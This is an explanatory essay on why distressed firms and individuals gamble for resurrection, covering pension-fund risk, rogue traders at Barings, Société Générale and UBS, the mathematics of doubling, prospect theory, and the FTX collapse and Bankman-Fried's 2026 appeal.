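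Corporate pension funds offer a test that is closer to deposit insurance. Many American employers promise their workers a fixed pension and set money aside to pay for it. If a company goes bankrupt and the fund is short, a government insurer pays most of the promised pensions. A struggling company with an underfunded plan therefore has much the same reason to take risks as a weak bank with insured deposits. It can do so by putting the pension fund's money into shares.

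Joshua Rauh found the opposite in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (2009). Companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pension plans put more of the plans' money into government bonds and cash, while strong companies with well-funded plans put more into shares. The same company also tended to shift towards safer assets as its finances worsened. One likely reason is that a company must pay more into its pension fund if the investments do badly, and a weak company might not survive the extra payments. The pension insurer bears the loss only after bankruptcy, so managers who hope to avoid bankruptcy still have a reason to avoid investment losses.

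Small drug companies behave more like gamblers. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein, 2004) compared 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Companies that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that the drug works. But their drugs had worse results in the second phase and were less likely to go further or win approval.

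An established company can drop a weak drug and work on another. A small company with only one promising drug may have no reason to exist without it, so its managers have a strong motive to keep going. The difference was larger among small companies with plenty of cash, which suggests that they were not trying to avoid bankruptcy. The managers faced failure, and shareholders rather than creditors paid for the extra trials. Some managers may also have believed in a drug they had worked on for years.

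### Rigidity and the focus of attention

The option argument assumes that people in trouble work out which choice gives them the best chance and take it. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) and argued that people under threat instead consider less information and fall back on familiar responses, while organisations concentrate decisions at the top and tighten control over spending. These responses can help if the organisation has faced the same threat before, but they are harmful if survival requires something new.

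Rigidity could explain some of the caution that Ben-David and colleagues found, since cutting staff, branches and dividends is a familiar response to losses. It could also explain the Italian banks that left their lending to risky customers unchanged. Those banks might look like gamblers because their loans became riskier as the borrowers weakened, even if nobody had chosen a riskier strategy. The same could be true of a property lender that keeps making property loans in a falling market.

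The two accounts make different predictions about new activities. A gambler should be willing to enter an unfamiliar business that offers a big enough win, whereas a rigid organisation should stay with what it knows. The thrifts that moved from home loans into casinos and windmill farms do not fit the rigidity account. Selling a hedge at a profit is harder to classify, because it may be a deliberate bet or a routine way to improve the year's results.

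In *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* (1992), James March and Zur Shapira modelled how the same manager might be both bold and cautious. Decision-makers in their model focus on either a target or the point at which they would cease to survive. Those below their target take more risk when they focus on reaching it, while those focused on survival take less risk as the danger gets closer.

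Suppose a company aims for a profit of $10 million and would have to close if it lost $20 million. At a profit of $7 million, its managers may take more risk to reach the target. After a loss of $15 million, they may forget the target and cut every risk they can. This would explain why moderately disappointing results can encourage risk-taking, while serious distress often discourages it.

The model does not predict which reference point a manager will notice, so it is easy to fit to almost any behaviour afterwards. It also works best when caution can still secure survival. If a manager is certain to fail without a big win, thinking about survival gives them no reason to avoid the gamble.

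### What separates the gamblers

The most important difference is probably whether caution offers a way to survive. Roughly three quarters of the distressed banks in Ben-David and colleagues' study were still open three years later, so most had good reason to believe that shrinking and raising capital might work. Baugur and the other leveraged owners in Iceland had much less reason to believe that caution might save them. A firm's reported equity is therefore a poor guide to whether it will gamble, unless that figure also reflects the position of the people in charge.

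Whether a distressed bank or firm gambles also depends on who controls it. A slow recovery can be enough for a salaried bank manager, but a controlling owner may need one large enough to save a fortune built on debt. Managers are not always cautious, however. The head of a company with only one drug may be as unwilling to abandon it as an owner would be, because stopping development would end the manager's job, just as a failed trial would.

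Lenders and depositors can also stop a gamble if they have both the power to withdraw their money and a reason to check how it is being used. Oil companies with short-term debt soon had to persuade their lenders to renew it, whereas insured depositors had little reason to monitor their banks. Silicon Valley Bank shows that the power to withdraw is not enough. Most of its deposits were uninsured and depositors could withdraw them at any time, but they did not run until March 2023, after the bank had spent months with almost no hedges.

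Finally, the gambler needs a bet large enough to matter that others will allow or fail to notice. A bank that doubles its property lending has to find borrowers and report the loans, which gives supervisors some chance to intervene. Removing a hedge or lending through a web of related companies can change the bank's prospects just as much without reducing its reported capital.

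## Why do rogue traders keep increasing their bets?

A rogue trader is an employee who secretly takes risks that the employer has forbidden. The bank is usually healthy when the trader starts, so its owners have no reason to gamble. But a trader who has hidden a large loss is personally close to failure, and the bank bears the cost if an attempt to win the money back fails. Official inquiries and court records describe how the rogue traders Nick Leeson (Barings), Jérôme Kerviel (Société Générale) and Kweku Adoboli (UBS) built up their bets, but their motives are harder to establish.

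### Nick Leeson and account 88888

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. In July 1992 its subsidiary in Singapore began trading on the local futures exchange. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades. He dealt mainly in Nikkei 225 futures, contracts that gain or lose money as an index of Japanese share prices moves. Barings believed that he bought futures in Singapore and sold the same amount in Osaka, or the reverse, whenever the prices differed slightly. The two positions would cancel out, so the business should have carried almost no risk.

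Brown and Steenbeek report in *Doubling* that Leeson opened account 88888 two days after trading began. He described it as an error account, which traders use to hold small mistakes until they can correct them, usually the same day. Within a week he had ordered a software change that removed it from reports of the firm's trading. He then used it to hold forbidden bets, and altered the prices of trades so that profits appeared in accounts visible to London and losses went into the hidden one.

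The official British inquiry published its findings in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The case study *Not Just One Man* reproduces its figures for what Leeson reported and what he actually made, here in millions of pounds:

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Total hidden loss at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | 21 | 23 |
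| 1994 | 28.5 | 185 | 208 |
| January–February 1995 | 18.6 | 619 | 827 |

Closing his positions brought the total loss to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million at the end of 1994, so it might have survived if someone had discovered the loss then.

The yearly totals don't show some of Leeson's recoveries. Brown and Steenbeek report that until October 1993 he always won back what he had lost. In his memoir, which they quote, he describes turning a £6 million loss into a profit in July 1993 and feeling relieved that the strain was over, but he used the account again the following Monday.

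Leeson could not just hold a losing position and wait. As a futures position loses money, the exchange demands cash, called margin, and a trader who cannot pay has to close the position. He raised some of the cash by selling options that would cost him little if the Nikkei stayed near its current level but could cost him almost any amount if it moved far. Most of the rest came from London. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, told Parliament that managers there seemed to think they were lending to clients, and that nobody checked the requests against actual trades (Hansard, 1995). Much like the insured depositors of the savings and loans, head office kept supplying money without asking how he used it.

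On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, Japan. According to *Not Just One Man*, the hidden account had no net position in Nikkei futures at that point, but Leeson's options would lose heavily if share prices fell. On 20 January he bought 10,814 futures contracts. The Nikkei dropped about 1,000 points on the next trading day. He held 27,158 contracts by 27 January and 60,846, worth about $7 billion, by 22 February. He may have thought the market had overreacted to the earthquake, or hoped his purchases would hold prices up and protect the options.

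In early February Leeson briefly recovered everything he had lost since the start of the year, though not the £208 million he had lost before that. Then the markets turned against him again, and he lost £547 million in the last three weeks (Davis 1995, *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled*). On 23 February Barings could not meet its margin payments, and Leeson fled. A court in Singapore later sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

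### How doubling works

Suppose a gambler bets 1 on the toss of a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss. If she loses three times and then wins, she has lost 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and won 8, so she is ahead by 1. The first win leaves her ahead by 1 however long the losing run.

She may run out of money before she wins. Ten losses in a row cost 1,023, and she would need another 1,024 for the next bet. If she can afford only ten bets, then on average she gains 1 in 1,023 of every 1,024 runs and loses 1,023 in the other. The gains and losses cancel, so doubling does not improve the odds of a fair game but replaces many small losses with a rare large one.

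Rare losses become likely if a gambler plays for long enough. If each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a ruinous losing streak, the chance of at least one over 1,000 runs is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or about 62%. The other 38% of gamblers finish with 1,000 successful runs. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a trader who doubles the bet after each loss can look highly skilled until the large loss comes. Before it does, employers may trust the trader with more money, which makes the loss larger.

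Doubling is a form of bold play, the strategy that gives a gambler the best chance of reaching a target when the odds are unfavourable. A gambler with 1,023 who wants 1,024 would bet 1, then 2, then 4, doubling the bet after each loss. Doubling is therefore sensible for a trader who must get back to zero and does not care how much the bank loses if the attempt fails.

When the market falls, a trader who doubles his position halves the rise he needs to break even. If he buys one Nikkei contract at 19,000 and the index falls to 18,000, he needs a rise of 1,000 points. If he then buys a second contract at 18,000, he needs a rise of only 500, but another fall of 1,000 points will cost him twice as much as the first.

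Leeson wrote that he was "increasingly sure that my doubling up and doubling up would pay off". Brown and Steenbeek tested this description against his positions during his last month and found that his position grew as his losses grew, and that he sold only when he was ahead. The link between position and losses is partly automatic, since a growing position in a falling market produces growing losses whatever the trader's strategy.

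Their test of total trading volume avoids that problem. From November 1994 until the collapse, trading in Nikkei futures in Singapore rose after days when prices moved against Leeson, and rose more after larger moves. Favourable days had no significant effect. This supports the doubling story, although a weaker pattern of the same kind continued after he left. Brown and Steenbeek found no sign of doubling in the volume of Japanese government bond futures, in which he also had a huge position. He probably increased his Nikkei bets in response to losses, but he did not mechanically double them after each one.

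### Kerviel and Adoboli

Jérôme Kerviel traded at the French bank Société Générale. The bank's internal inquiry, *Mission Green* (2008), dates his first fictitious trades to July 2005, when he was hiding a position of about €10 million in an insurer's shares. He entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel his real ones, then deleted them before anyone asked the other party to confirm them.

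From January 2007 he bet on a fall in European share indices, and by the end of June this position had reached €28 billion. Share prices had risen over those months, so he was probably adding to a losing bet. He closed it in August, after prices had fallen, and made a similar bet in the autumn. By the end of the year he had closed that one too and made about €1.5 billion in total. He hid this profit because reporting it would have revealed positions more than 200 times the €125 million risk limit for his whole desk.

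Between 2 and 18 January 2008 Kerviel built a new position of €49 billion, this time betting that prices would rise. The bank discovered it and sold everything over three days, losing €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profit from 2007. The inquiry found no sign that he had stolen money, but some of his secret profits were included in his official results, which raised the bonus he could expect. A French court later sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended.

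Kweku Adoboli, a trader at the Swiss bank UBS in London, faced charges covering October 2008 to September 2011 (BBC, *Kweku Adoboli jailed for fraud over £1.4bn UBS loss*). He booked fictitious trades to make it seem that he had protected the bank against losses on his real ones. The jury convicted him of fraud even for the earlier period, when his trading caused no provable loss (Keith 2012, *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith*). Prosecutors also accused him of hiding profits so that he could add them to his official results when it suited him (City AM, *Former UBS trader jailed for seven years*).

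In 2011 Adoboli bet that the market would rise, but it fell. He then took larger and larger positions, in what the judge called "a desperate attempt to recoup those losses". At one point UBS stood to lose $11.8 billion, and it eventually lost $2.25 billion. Adoboli told the jury that his managers knew what he was doing and encouraged him to take risks. The judge sentenced him to seven years.

All three men therefore began their deception before the losses that made them notorious. For Kerviel and Adoboli, there is no evidence that a large loss came first. A simpler motive for starting is the incentive traders face: one who makes big profits gets a bonus and a reputation, while the bank pays for big losses. This is risk-shifting but not gambling for resurrection, because the trader is not yet in danger.

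### When discovery would end the trader's career

A trader who has hidden a large loss may gamble for resurrection because he expects to lose his job and perhaps go to prison if he is caught, whether the loss is £200 million or £800 million. A bigger bet then adds little to what he personally stands to lose, and winning might let him erase the loss before anyone finds it.

Suppose a trader is hiding a loss. Keeping his career is worth 100 to him, confessing now is worth 10, and getting caught later with a larger loss is worth −20 because his prison sentence would be longer. If a bet has a chance p of recovering the loss, his average payoff from taking it is 100p − 20(1 − p), which is more than 10 if p is above 25%. He therefore takes a fair double-or-nothing bet, which has a 50% chance of recovering the loss. He would refuse it only if getting caught later were worth less than −80.

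The trader's choice depends heavily on the difference between confessing now and getting caught later. Suppose the law punishes both much more harshly, so that confessing is worth −60 and getting caught later is worth −90. The difference is still 30, but the trader now bets if his chance of recovery is above 16%. Harsher punishment may discourage people from starting, but it can also make those who have already started more willing to keep betting.

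This explains why the threat of prison may not stop a trader who is already hiding a loss. The owners of an insolvent bank can lose only what they invested, but Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli all went ahead even though they risked prison. Inquiries cover only the traders who were not deterred, however. Others may have confessed early or never begun, so these cases do not show that punishment has little effect in general.

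### When people chase losses

People can chase losses even when they have nothing to hide and must bear the losses themselves. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's **prospect theory** proposes an explanation. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the amount they started with, rather than by their total wealth. Each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so someone who is already behind may risk losing more for a chance to break even.

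In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000. The choices were hypothetical, but the pattern has been replicated. For *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the study's questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the results held up, though some were weaker.

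The theory can also indicate how bad a bet people will accept. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated a formula under which doubling a loss makes it feel about 1.84 times as bad. Someone who has lost 100 would then take a bet that either cancels the loss or doubles it if the chance of winning was above about 46%. They also estimated that people give too little weight to fairly high probabilities of loss, which lowers the threshold to about 36%. Loss-chasing can therefore lead people to accept clearly unfavourable odds, but not hopeless ones. By comparison, the threshold for the trader who fears exposure was 25% or lower.

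Professional traders chase losses even with their own money. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005), Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found that Chicago bond futures traders who traded for their own accounts tended to take more risk in the afternoon if they had lost money in the morning. These traders had no losses to hide from an employer, so fear of exposure cannot explain the behaviour.

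Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether people take more or less risk after losing. Alex Imas argued in *The Realization Effect* (2016) that the answer depends on whether the loss is final. He gave participants $8 and let them bet up to $2 in each of four rounds. Each bet had a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake, and otherwise the participant lost the stake. Before the fourth round, some participants had to hand over the money they had lost, while the others settled up only at the end. Participants who had handed over their losses bet less in the fourth round than in the third, while those with a **paper loss**, one they had not yet settled, bet more.

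Christoph Merkle, Jan Müller-Dethard and Martin Weber replicated this result in *Closing a mental account* (2021) and found a similar difference after gains. But they found the effect only for bets like Imas's, which offer a small chance of a large win. This limits what we can infer about rogue traders from the experiment, because a single bet on a share index has roughly balanced gains and losses, and a doubling strategy offers frequent small gains and a rare disastrous loss.

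It is also unclear whether Leeson's losses were still paper losses. Barings was paying cash to the exchange, so the bank's money had already gone. But none of that cash came from Leeson, and the hidden account stayed open, so he could still think of the loss as something he might reverse.

People who keep increasing their bets did not necessarily plan to. Rawley Heimer, Zwetelina Iliewa, Imas and Weber report in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (2025) that people tend to plan on stopping if they lose and continuing if they win, then do the opposite. A trader may sincerely intend to take one more small risk and stop if it fails.

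### Which explanation fits the cases?

The two explanations imply different behavior after small losses. A trader who expects only a reprimand for confessing has little reason to gamble for resurrection, but may still chase the loss. Kerviel faced roughly this situation in July 2005, when his manager noticed an unprotected position of about €10 million and gave him an informal warning. Fear of ruin is therefore a poor explanation for his early trades.

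The two explanations also differ on what a trader should do after someone else closes his position. If Imas's result applies to rogue traders, a loss-chaser should become more cautious once the loss is final. A trader who expects to lose his career would still want to gamble if he could. The three cases can't test this, because none of the men was still trading for his bank when it closed his positions.

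Leeson's behaviour in early February 1995 is more informative. He recovered that year's losses, which should have made him more cautious if he was chasing them, but he went on to build his largest position. This fits fear of exposure, since he still had more than £200 million to hide. It could also fit loss-chasing if he measured his losses from zero in the hidden account rather than from his position at the start of the year. The official inquiry could not determine his motives, partly because he refused to cooperate.

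The traders' last weeks at Barings and UBS look most like gambling for resurrection. Each man had a hidden loss too large to explain away, and only a big win could have saved his career. Loss-chasing probably made it harder to stop earlier, when the losses were still small enough to admit. Both men may also have believed that prices would recover. The judge accepted that Adoboli had expected the market to fall in 2011 but had let others persuade him that it would rise.

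Neither explanation accounts for Leeson's return to the hidden account in July 1993, when he had just won back his losses. Leeson called it an addiction, though he also had a reputation as a star trader to maintain. Kerviel's last bet is even harder to explain. He began 2008 with a secret profit of €1.5 billion and no open bets on share indices, so he had no loss to recover. Prices fell while he was buying, which may have led him to buy more but doesn't explain why he started.

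## Was the last phase of FTX a gamble for resurrection?

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. Unlike a rogue trader, who hides bets from the bank's owners, he was an owner himself and controlled both firms. Alameda secretly borrowed the money and coins that customers kept at FTX. When Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back in June 2022, it repaid them with customers' deposits, and in November FTX went bankrupt. From June onwards Bankman-Fried had the incentives of someone gambling for resurrection. But he had been using customers' money since well before the crisis, so the need to survive cannot explain everything he did.

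Most of what outsiders know comes from Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, when a jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the opinion that upheld the conviction, sets out the trial evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution, as appeal courts must. The main witnesses were Caroline Ellison, who succeeded Bankman-Fried as head of Alameda, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with prosecutors, which gave them a reason to blame him. However, spreadsheets, computer code and a secret recording support much of their account.

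### Customers' money before the crash

Alameda was FTX's main market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that customers can trade. A market maker may need some credit from the exchange. Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote special privileges into FTX's code that gave Alameda a $65 billion credit line, several times what all of FTX's customers traded in a day. Some of the money that customers thought they were sending to FTX went straight into Alameda's bank account.

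The Block's *Inside the trial* (2023) reports Ellison's testimony that the borrowing began while Bankman-Fried still ran Alameda. In 2020 she asked him whether auditors would notice the credit line, and he told her they wouldn't look at it. In 2021 he authorised the use of customer deposits to complete a $2.1 billion buyback of FTX shares from Binance, a rival exchange.

Late that year he asked Ellison to assess a plan to put billions more into startups. Weiss (2023) reports that she warned him about the risk of borrowing $3 billion to do this, and that he went ahead anyway. Many of Alameda's loans were open-term, so the lender could demand repayment at any time, whereas a stake in a startup can take years to sell.

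Part of the collateral was FTT, a token that FTX had created. Alameda received 60–70% of all FTT for free, and Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to secretly buy more whenever the price fell below $1. Alameda was therefore borrowing against a token whose value depended on people's confidence in FTX.

### The lenders want their money back

On May 7, 2022, Ellison wrote to Bankman-Fried that "things are going better". That night Terra, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth exactly one dollar, lost its link to the dollar and started a crash that wiped out $45 billion. In June the crypto hedge fund Three Arrows Capital collapsed, and lenders began to recall their loans to Alameda. One of them, Genesis, asked for $500 million, according to Blockworks' *SBF demanded 7 versions of Alameda's balance sheet, Ellison testifies*. (Parker dates the crypto crash to late summer, but also reports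 that Alameda had lost most of its net worth by June, which agrees with the witnesses.)

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay every recalled loan and knew the money would have to come from FTX's customers. White reports in *The FTX trial, day six* that Ellison thought there was "some chance that we would be able to fix things somehow", perhaps because Bankman-Fried could raise money from investors.

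Genesis also wanted an up-to-date balance sheet. By then Alameda was borrowing about $10 billion from FTX and had lent $5 billion to its own executives and related companies. Ellison said Bankman-Fried asked her for other ways to present the figures, so she prepared seven. The Block's *Caroline Ellison prepared 7 different balance sheets to present to Genesis* (2023) reports that he chose one that did not disclose $9.9 billion owed to FTX customers. He told the jury he did not recall discussing the alternatives with her, according to Blockworks' *He said, she said*.

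Repaying Genesis with customers' money left Alameda's total debt unchanged but made the customers its creditors in Genesis's place. Genesis had chosen to lend, had seen some accounts and could demand its money when it became nervous. The customers did not know they were lending to Alameda, so they could not charge interest for the risk or ask for collateral. Bankman-Fried gained time, and if prices did not recover, the customers would bear losses that would otherwise have fallen on professional lenders.

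### Rescues and new investments

While Alameda was using deposits to repay its lenders, Bankman-Fried was offering to save other crypto companies. FTX agreed to give the lender BlockFi a $400 million credit line, with an option to buy the company. Alameda offered another lender, Voyager, $200 million and 15,000 bitcoin. Newspapers compared Bankman-Fried to J. P. Morgan, the banker who organised rescues in the panic of 1907.

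Both companies had lent money to Alameda, so their failure could have led to further demands for repayment. Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried talked about moving BlockFi's assets onto FTX, where Alameda could presumably have borrowed them. The rescues may therefore have been partly an attempt to get money, as well as a show of strength.

FTX also kept making new investments. In September 2022 its venture arm led a $300 million funding round for the startup Mysten Labs and agreed to buy 30% of the investment firm SkyBridge Capital. That month Singh learned that Alameda owed FTX about $13 billion. He testified that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" when they discussed it. By October Bankman-Fried was talking about selling FTX shares to outside investors, mainly the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, but no sale followed.

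### The run

On November 2 the news site CoinDesk published details of an Alameda balance sheet that listed $14.6 billion of assets, of which about $5.8 billion was FTT. Four days later Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. According to Bankman-Fried, customers withdrew about $5 billion from FTX that day.

On November 7 Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine," but he deleted the message soon afterwards. On November 8 Binance signed a non-binding agreement to buy FTX, but it pulled out the next day after looking at the accounts. Bankman-Fried approached other investors for as much as $8 billion without success. On November 11 he resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy.

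His replacement, John Ray, had managed the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron. In his first declaration to the court, Ray wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" and warned against relying on the balance sheets drawn up under Bankman-Fried. The figures below are therefore approximate. Net asset value means the market value of Alameda's assets minus its debts.

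| Date | Owed to FTX or its customers | Alameda's net asset value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | no firm figure | over $40 billion | Parker |
| June 2022 | $9.9 billion | $6 billion or $10 billion | The Block (debt); Blockworks and Parker (value) |
| September 2022 | $13 billion | no firm figure | Singh's testimony |
| October 2022 | $8 billion | $10 billion | Bankman-Fried's testimony |
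| November 2022 | $8 billion | slightly above zero | Judge's estimate (debt); Bankman-Fried's testimony (value) |

Singh and Bankman-Fried may have been counting different accounts, so the debt did not necessarily fall by $5 billion between September and October. The last debt figure is trial judge Lewis Kaplan's figure for customers' losses, as Neumeister reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). Kaplan put investors' losses at another $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion.

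A large net asset value did not mean that Alameda could repay the customers. Suppose a firm owes 10 and owns 4 in assets it can sell at once, plus 16 in a token created by its sister company. Its net asset value is 10. If the token loses 90% of its price, the firm's assets are worth only 5.6 and it is short by 4.4. The token is most likely to crash when customers lose faith in the sister company, which is also when they all ask for their money. Trying to sell the tokens would also push the price down.

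### A gamble to survive

All three conditions for gambling for resurrection held from June. Alameda could not meet its lenders' demands without customers' money, and a default would probably have exposed how much it had already taken. A strong recovery in crypto prices, or a large enough outside investment, could have filled the gap before anyone noticed. Bankman-Fried would lose his companies if he stopped, so customers would bear most of the extra loss if he continued. His main bet was to hide the loss and wait, much like a bank that keeps lending to a customer who cannot repay.

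Some of his other choices fit less well with a gamble for resurrection. An actor who needs a big win should want variance, but Bankman-Fried complained that Alameda had too much of it. Earlier in 2022 he had suggested betting against American shares, which tended to fall when crypto prices did. Ellison did not do so, and in about August he told her that she was to blame for Alameda's condition because she had not hedged. She said in court that he had chosen the investments and the borrowing that made the firm so fragile. He made these complaints after prices had fallen, so they may show regret rather than a wish to take less risk from then on.

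The September investments are also hard to explain as attempts to save FTX. A stake in a young company could not produce billions in cash within months, and buying it used money that customers might soon demand. The investments make more sense if Bankman-Fried did not think failure was close, or if he thought suddenly stopping them would alarm people.

### Closer to looting?

The strongest objection to the survival story is that Bankman-Fried took customers' money while he was still rich enough not to need it. Alameda used customer deposits for the Binance deal in 2021, when its net asset value was rising towards $40 billion. In January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion, and Bankman-Fried could have sold some of his large stake to repay the customers.

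Some of the money went into personal property, political donations and celebrity endorsements. Parker writes that Bankman-Fried used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank". This resembles looting, but Bankman-Fried had a lot to lose if FTX failed, and he put most of the money into further ventures instead of somewhere safe from creditors. The $5 billion in loans to executives, for example, paid for startup investments and political donations. He misappropriated the money early, as a looter might, but there is little sign that he wanted or expected a bankruptcy.

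Sam Bankman-Fried's franchise was so valuable that banking theory would predict caution. He may have taken the risks anyway because he thought he was very unlikely to get caught, or because he did not treat the possible loss of everything as a reason to avoid a bet.

### Coin flips

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself "truly risk neutral". A risk-neutral person judges a bet only by its average result. As an example, she said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made the world more than twice as good. Reports of the terms differ slightly. Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023) reproduces a courtroom post with the wording "twice as good", which would make the flip exactly fair.

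This attitude becomes a problem when the bets repeat. Suppose heads makes the world 2.1 times as good and tails destroys it. Each flip raises the world's average value by 5%, and ten flips raise it by 63%. But the world survives all ten flips only once in 1,024 tries. The average is high because in that one case the world becomes about 1,668 times as good.

Bankman-Fried had expressed similar views in public before he had any reason to justify himself. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said he would play, as a pure hypothetical, with caveats about whether a second Earth would double the value. Cowen pointed out that anyone who kept playing would almost certainly end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that they might instead end up with something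 enormously valuable.

Bankman-Fried applied the idea to money in a Twitter thread in December 2020. His example was a person with $100,000 who could make a single bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. Under the **Kelly criterion**, a formula that maximises the long-run growth of a gambler's wealth, that person should stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would stake more like $50,000, because he planned to give his fortune away and thought the last dollar would do almost as much good as the first. Anyone who made such a bet five times would have a 59% chance of losing all five. Those losses would leave them with about $3,100 if they staked half of their remaining money each time, or about $59,000 if they staked a tenth.

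This explanation fits the late 2021 investments better than the other two. It also suggests why Bankman-Fried would endanger a $32 billion company. But it does not explain the lies, because an investor can take enormous risks with money from people who know the odds, and FTX's customers did not know them.

Risk neutrality alone does not lead to gambling for resurrection. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian who thought that only the greatest good for the greatest number mattered (Fortune, 2023). A utilitarian must count the customers' losses in full, so he would refuse the bets that lose on average but still appeal to the owners of an insolvent bank. Bankman-Fried may have sincerely believed that his bets were good for everyone on average, though he may also have found that belief convenient once he needed them to pay off.

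The two motives probably mattered at different times. His appetite for huge bets, and his willingness to make them with other people's money, put FTX in danger. After June 2022, even a more cautious person in his position would have been tempted to keep going, because stopping meant admitting what had already happened. His deception, like Kerviel's and Adoboli's, began before the disaster.

### Short of cash or insolvent?

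Bankman-Fried's defence is that FTX was illiquid but solvent. He told the jury that when he learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX in October 2022, he believed that Alameda's assets still exceeded its debts, including the $8 billion, by $10 billion. On this view, customers would eventually have received all their money. His lawyers argued in 2024 that the public had wrongly decided he was a thief before the police arrested him, according to Fortune (2024).

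Bankman-Fried still maintains that the companies had more assets than liabilities before, during and after the bankruptcy filing. Comparing assets with debts is an ordinary test of solvency, so White is a little unfair to call this definition his own invention in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. His argument is weak because of what he counts as an asset and when he values it. FTT could not be used to pay FTX's customers if FTX failed, and the bankruptcy judge later valued it at zero. He himself testified that the price falls of early November cut Alameda's net asset value from about $10 billion to just above zero, and that he deleted his reassuring message for this reason. His claims are also less credible because Kaplan found at sentencing that he had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

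The argument has continued because of how much customers later recovered. In October 2024 the bankruptcy court approved a plan to pay most of them about 118% of what their accounts had been worth when FTX failed. Some of the money came from a stake in the AI company Anthropic that had cost $500 million and that the bankruptcy estate sold for about $1.3 billion. Rising crypto prices added more.

The percentage overstates how well customers did, because the plan valued each bitcoin at its November 2022 price of about $16,900. A customer who had left one bitcoin at FTX would get just under $20,000, at a time when a bitcoin cost over $60,000.

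The recoveries are also weak evidence of whether FTX was solvent in November 2022, because nobody could have sold the assets then at 2024 prices. They show that Bankman-Fried's gamble was not hopeless. If customers had left their deposits alone for another two years, he might have covered the shortfall and kept the profit. But the customers would still have carried the risk without knowing it. When his lawyers wanted to tell the jury about the Anthropic stake, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried's conduct to robbing the Federal Reserve, spending the money on lottery tickets and winning.

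The Supreme Court further weakened this defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that a person who obtains money through an important lie commits fraud even without intending the victim to lose money overall. On June 12, 2026, the appeals court relied on that ruling when it upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and 25-year sentence. The appeals court did not decide whether his investments were good, because a later profit would not have made the deception legal.

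Kaplan had already refused him a new trial in April, as Bloomberg reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), and no decision had been reported by early December. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, though The Next Web reports that President Trump had said he had "no intention" of granting one.

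### Reputation as a way to keep gambling

Bankman-Fried took great care of his reputation. Ellison testified that he considered his untidy hair "very valuable", and that they exchanged their luxury company cars for a Toyota and a Honda because he thought these were better for his image. He advised employees not to write down anything they would not want to see on the front page of the *New York Times*.

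FTX had no deposit insurance to keep customers from leaving, so it relied on their trust in Bankman-Fried. As long as they believed he kept their money safe, they left it where Alameda could use it. The offers to rescue BlockFi and Voyager strengthened that belief when Alameda most depended on it, since few people would suspect a man who was bailing out competitors of being unable to repay his own customers.

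A frank admission in June 2022 would have ruined Bankman-Fried, and might well have sent him to prison for what he had already taken. But each time he reassured people instead, he persuaded more of them to keep their money at FTX and gave prosecutors another false statement to show the jury. Parker explains that the gap between Bankman-Fried's public promises and the missing money was direct evidence that he knew what he had done.

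A person who values his reputation would normally avoid a fraud that could destroy it. By June, however, Bankman-Fried would have lost his reputation at once by telling the truth, and lying again gave him some chance of keeping it. Kaplan described the whole crime in similar terms at the sentencing, when he told the court that Bankman-Fried regretted making a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught.

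## When does reputation, law or supervision stop a gamble?

Bankman-Fried's reputation gave him no reason to stop in June 2022, because admitting the truth would have ruined it anyway. Reputation deters a gamble only if an honest failure would leave it intact and a failed gamble would ruin it. If both would ruin it, the actor can't protect it by holding back. Supervisors, courts or creditors then have to restrain the actor, and most of them can do so only if they notice the gamble in time.

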